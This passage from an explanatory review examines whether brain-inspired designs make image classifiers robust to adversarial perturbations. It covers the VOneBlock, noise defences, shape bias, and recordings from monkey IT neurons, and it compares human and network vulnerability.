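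Dapello and colleagues then replaced the first stage of several networks with a fixed model of V1, the VOneBlock. It passes the picture through 512 striped filters, with orientations and sizes drawn from measurements of real cells. Half of the filters imitate "simple" cells, which respond to a stripe in one exact position, and half imitate "complex" cells, which still respond if the stripe shifts slightly. The block then adds random noise that is larger for stronger responses, as in real neurons. The researchers trained the rest of the network as usual.

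The table shows accuracy on ImageNet photographs for versions of ResNet-50. The attacks were white-box. Under the L∞ norm, they could change each pixel value by at most one brightness step, and the limits under two other norms were similarly small.

| Version of ResNet-50 | Small attacks | Ordinary distortions | Unaltered pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 16.4% | 38.8% | 75.6% |
| Adversarial training | 52.3% | 32.3% | 62.4% |
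| Training with noise and restyled pictures | 17.3% | 52.6% | 74.1% |
| VOneBlock, ordinary training | 51.1% | 40.0% | 71.7% |

The VOneBlock almost matched adversarial training against these attacks and lost much less accuracy on unaltered pictures. But without the noise, accuracy under attack fell by 30.6 points, nearly all of the 34.7 points that the VOneBlock had added. A network trained with noise but attacked and tested without it kept over half of the gain, so besides hindering the attack, the noise had also made the later layers rely on patterns that are harder to disrupt.

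Close resemblance to V1 mattered less. When the researchers drew the filters evenly from the biological range rather than in the proportions measured in monkeys, accuracy under attack hardly changed. The versions with and without noise also predicted V1 responses about equally well, though they differed greatly in robustness. The correlation across the 30 networks therefore does not show that resembling V1 makes a network robust.

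The attacks were also weak. The two L∞ budgets were a quarter of a brightness step and one full step, while the usual budget for ImageNet is four steps. When it accepted the paper, NeurIPS (2020) mentioned reviewers' concerns about the strength of the robustness tests.

In *Wavelets Beat Monkeys at Adversarial Robustness*, Su and Kempe (2023) retested the VOneBlock on CIFAR-10 with the standard budget of eight steps and a small three-layer network. Under PGD, the network classified 9.5% of pictures correctly, about chance level for ten classes, compared with 31.5% for adversarial training. They then replaced the V1 filters with wavelets, which split a picture into patterns of different sizes, and added plain random noise. This version classified up to 24.8% of pictures correctly under PGD, but almost none when the noise was removed.

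Even 24.8% may be too high, because noise makes gradients unreliable and an attack that takes more samples can average the noise out. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, show how large this effect can be. The defence they attacked combines several noisy copies of a picture at different resolutions, an idea partly inspired by biology, and merges the answers from several layers of the network. With AutoAttack, the defence still classified 62% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly. Zhang and colleagues reduced this to 11% by computing perturbations on a version with a simpler merging rule, averaging the gradient over many random draws and taking more steps.

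Small changes still fooled this defence easily, although many people had found it convincing because an attack with no limit on the size of its changes produced pictures that looked like the target class, as attacks on adversarially trained networks do. Zhang and colleagues conclude that analogies with human vision can suggest ideas for a defence but are not trustworthy evidence that it works. A bug in the first version of their report allowed perturbations ten times larger than the limit, and the figures above are the corrected ones.

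### Shape and texture

In 2019, Robert Geirhos and colleagues made pictures in which shape and texture conflicted, such as the outline of a cat filled with elephant skin. When people named an object that matched either the shape or the texture, they chose the shape about 96% of the time, compared with 22% for an ordinary ResNet-50. If networks depend on texture, an attacker might fool them by changing fine patterns that people ignore when they recognise an object by its outline.

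Geirhos and colleagues also trained ResNet-50 on photographs redone in the styles of different paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the label. The network then chose the shape about 81% of the time. Dapello and colleagues tested a network trained on a combination of such restyled pictures and noise (third row of the table above). It did best of the four networks on ordinary distortions, but under attack it was only 0.9 points better than the ordinary network. Training towards shape evidently helps with visible damage to a picture but does almost nothing against computed perturbations.

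Large models have since scored much closer to people on this test. In 2023, a Google model with 22 billion weights chose the shape 87% of the time. As with the LAION-C distortions, though, a high score does not show that a model resists perturbations computed against it.

Adding a V1 front end does not seem to give networks the sense of shape they lack either. *Does training with blurred images bring convolutional neural networks closer to humans* found that adding the VOneBlock to a network trained on blurred pictures hardly changed its recognition of shapes or filtered pictures. The earlier finding that perturbations from shape-reliant models influence people slightly more is still evidence that people use shape features, but it does not show that using them prevents attacks.

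### Feedback and a second look

In an ordinary image classifier, signals pass once from the first layer to the last. In the brain, later areas also send signals back to earlier ones, and a person can move their eyes and look again. If a perturbation pushed someone's first impression of a cat towards "dog", they could then pick up new evidence that it is a cat.

The brief-viewing experiments fit this idea, but a similar gap in errors appeared without a time limit, so lack of time cannot be the whole explanation. Loops inside a network do not guarantee protection. CORnet-S, one of the networks Dapello and colleagues tested, passes signals through some of its stages several times. When it lacked the VOneBlock, the stronger attacks reduced its accuracy nearly to chance, as they did for the other networks. CORnet-S has no connections from late stages back to early ones, so this result is only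 weak evidence about the longer loops in the brain.

Recordings from monkeys provide more direct evidence about whether repeated looks give protection. Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *Fooling the primate brain with minimal, targeted image manipulation*, perturbed photographs of human faces until 14 networks classified them as monkey faces. They then recorded from face-responsive neurons in monkeys that held their gaze still while each picture appeared for a tenth of a second. The perturbations had almost no effect on how the neurons distinguished the two kinds of face, even with an average change of about 28 brightness steps. The neurons therefore resisted the perturbations without eye movements or a long look.

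### Grammar and meaning

A listener who is unsure of a word can use the rest of the sentence to identify it. Suppose a faint perturbation alters "left" in "turn left at the light" so that the sound alone favours "lift" by 5 to 1. If grammar and meaning favour "left" by 99 to 1, the combined odds are still about 20 to 1 in favour of "left". Context does not help if the attacker aims for "right", which fits the sentence just as well.

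Experiments show that people repair speech in this way. In 1970, Richard Warren played 20 listeners a sentence in which a cough replaced one speech sound in the word "legislatures", and 19 said no sound was missing. However, a cough covers a sound completely and does not imitate another one. The same ability may protect people against adversarial perturbations, but this is conjecture.

Machines also use context, and the prefix attacks on Whisper showed that it can work against them. If context protects people, they must combine it with the sound differently from how Whisper does.

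The existing transcription tests used ordinary sentences, so they cannot separate how well people heard the words from how well they guessed them from context. An experiment could measure how much context contributes by having people and a recogniser transcribe the same perturbed words twice, once in their original sentences and once in random order. If people did much worse with the shuffled words, context would explain part of their resistance.

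### Learning from a moving world

An image classifier usually learns from separate labelled photographs. A child sees a cat walk, turn around and disappear behind a chair, and may hear and touch it too. A faint pixel pattern that happens to predict "cat" in a collection of photographs would rarely persist through all those changes of view, so a child would have little reason to learn it.

This could explain why people do not pick up the faint patterns that Ilyas and colleagues describe, but the evidence so far is indirect and mixed. Li, Wang and colleagues found such patterns less useful for training without labels, but the networks trained this way that Feather and colleagues tested still had metamers that people could not recognise. CLIP learned from captions as well as pictures and still accepted nonsense pictures, though captions are a poor substitute for touch and sound.

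A fair test of whether experience helps would be to train two networks of the same design, one on video and the other on the same frames in random order, and then attack both with full access to them. Without such a comparison, any benefit remains conjecture.

### Small changes and neurons in monkeys

All these proposals assume that something in the brain keeps small perturbations from having large effects. Guo, Lee and colleagues (*Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological*, 2022) looked for such stability in the inferior temporal cortex (IT), the last main stage of object recognition in monkeys. They recorded from 21 sites, each of which may pick up signals from several neurons.

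Nobody can compute the gradient through a monkey's brain, so they fitted an adversarially trained network to the recordings and attacked that instead. Each day they showed the monkey original and perturbed pictures, then used the new responses to improve the model for the next day. For each site i they measured

average over pictures of [the largest change found in rᵢ when ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε] / σᵢ,

where rᵢ is the site's response and σᵢ is the standard deviation of its responses to ordinary pictures. Dividing by σᵢ allows a comparison with units in artificial networks, whose outputs are on a different scale.

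The IT sites were about a tenth as sensitive as units near the end of an ordinary ResNet-50, but slightly more sensitive than units in two adversarially trained networks. The sites could be more sensitive than measured, because the attack relied on an imperfect model of them. At the smallest perturbation budget, improving the model between the second and sixth days increased the measured effect by a factor of 2.7.

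That smallest budget was an L2 length of 1, or an average change of about two-thirds of a brightness step. When people saw the original and altered pictures for a tenth of a second each, they correctly judged whether the two were identical only 51% of the time, close to guessing. At an average length of 4, or an average change of under three brightness steps, an altered picture from a site's least preferred category produced as strong a response as pictures from its most preferred one. At a length of 10, the response averaged 310 spikes a second, compared with 216 for the most preferred category, though the altered pictures usually looked nothing like that category.

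*Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations* reports six experiments with three monkeys. The researchers chose a pattern of activity across a group of IT sites, typically ten, and computed a change to each picture that should produce it. The responses typically moved 2.7 standard deviations in the chosen direction, and unwanted changes in other directions were much smaller. The researchers describe the changes to the pictures as nearly imperceptible, but they did not test what the monkeys, or people, saw.

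Their model also predicted that no single perturbation would work when added to many pictures. The researchers had to compute a new one for each picture, including each crop in sequences that imitated eye movements. This somewhat supports the idea that looking around protects people, since an attacker would have to anticipate each glance. However, this is a model's prediction, and no one in these experiments was looking around freely.

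### How behaviour could stay stable

Sensitive neurons need not lead to wrong answers, because a decision depends on many neurons together. Suppose the brain decides between "cat" and "dog" from a weighted sum of n responses, with weights w₁ to wₙ whose squares add up to one. If a perturbation changes the responses by Δr₁ to Δrₙ, the sum changes by

w₁Δr₁ + w₂Δr₂ + … + wₙΔrₙ.

Only the part of the change that lines up with the weights affects the decision. With 1,000 independent responses, a change in a random direction typically has about 1/√1,000, or 3%, of its length along the weights. A random shift of 2.7 standard deviations therefore moves the decision by only 0.09 standard deviations. If a typical cat picture lies 2 standard deviations from the boundary, that is too little to change the answer.

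An attacker who knew the weights could direct the whole 2.7 along them and change the answer, as in the toy model with 3,072 inputs. The monkey experiments do not show whether this is possible. *Noninvasive precision modulation* found that some directions of neural activity were much harder to move than others. The directions that matter for recognising objects may be among the hard ones, but nobody has shown this.

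Guo and colleagues suggest that a later brain area, or the IT neurons as a group, may correct errors by an unknown mechanism. They also raise the possibility that recognition in monkeys and people is not robust, and that nobody has found the perturbations that would fool them.

### The unequal test

People may seem robust only because every attack on them has been indirect, since attackers can't compute a gradient through a brain as they can through a model. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) warns that hiding a model's gradients can make attacks fail without removing the perturbations that would fool it. It calls for stronger, specially adapted attacks, including in comparisons with people. The defence that fell from 62% to 11% looked robust until someone attacked it properly, which nobody has been able to do to a person.

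Attacking a person by trial and error would take a very large number of answers. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values, and the simplest method changes them one at a time. Measuring how often people say "dog" with a standard error of one percentage point takes up to 2,500 answers, so estimating a single gradient would take up to about 376 million. Even that would be too imprecise, because changing one value would shift the answers by far less than a percentage point.

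Yuan and colleagues came closer to an equal test by using a model fitted to 22 face neurons in one monkey. They used the model to alter pictures of human faces so that the neurons would respond as they typically do to monkey faces. Judged by the neurons' responses, the best version of this attack succeeded on 19% of pictures, with a change of about 28 brightness steps. They also tested people, who saw each picture for 1.5 seconds and had no time limit for answering. Across all the methods they tried, it took much larger changes to switch the category for monkeys and people than for networks.

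This result is a weaker reply than it seems, because the attack relied on a poor model of the neurons. The model explained only about 40% of the variation in their responses to ordinary pictures, and models of this kind, fitted to ordinary pictures, did not predict the responses to altered ones. Guo and colleagues improved their model with responses to altered pictures and found that far smaller changes had large effects on individual sites. They measured single sites, not the category indicated by a whole group of neurons, so the two results do not contradict each other. Together, the results suggest that a better attack on people would reveal more vulnerability.

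The best reply to the objection is to compare people with a network that the attacker also could not access. Veerabadran and colleagues found that the faintest perturbations swayed such a network far more often than they swayed people. The attack used gradients from neither, so unequal access cannot explain the difference. The unseen network did have more in common with the attacked networks than people do, but that is part of the finding, since people do not share most of the weaknesses that networks share with one another.

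The comparison cannot rule out human weaknesses. Guo and colleagues propose looking for them as they did in monkeys. They would show people altered pictures, use the answers to improve a model of human judgements, and compute new perturbations from it. If the perturbations needed to change people's answers kept shrinking from one round to the next, weak attacks would explain much of the apparent human advantage. The case for real human robustness would be much stronger if the perturbations stopped shrinking while still large and visible, after many rounds with a model that predicted people's answers well.
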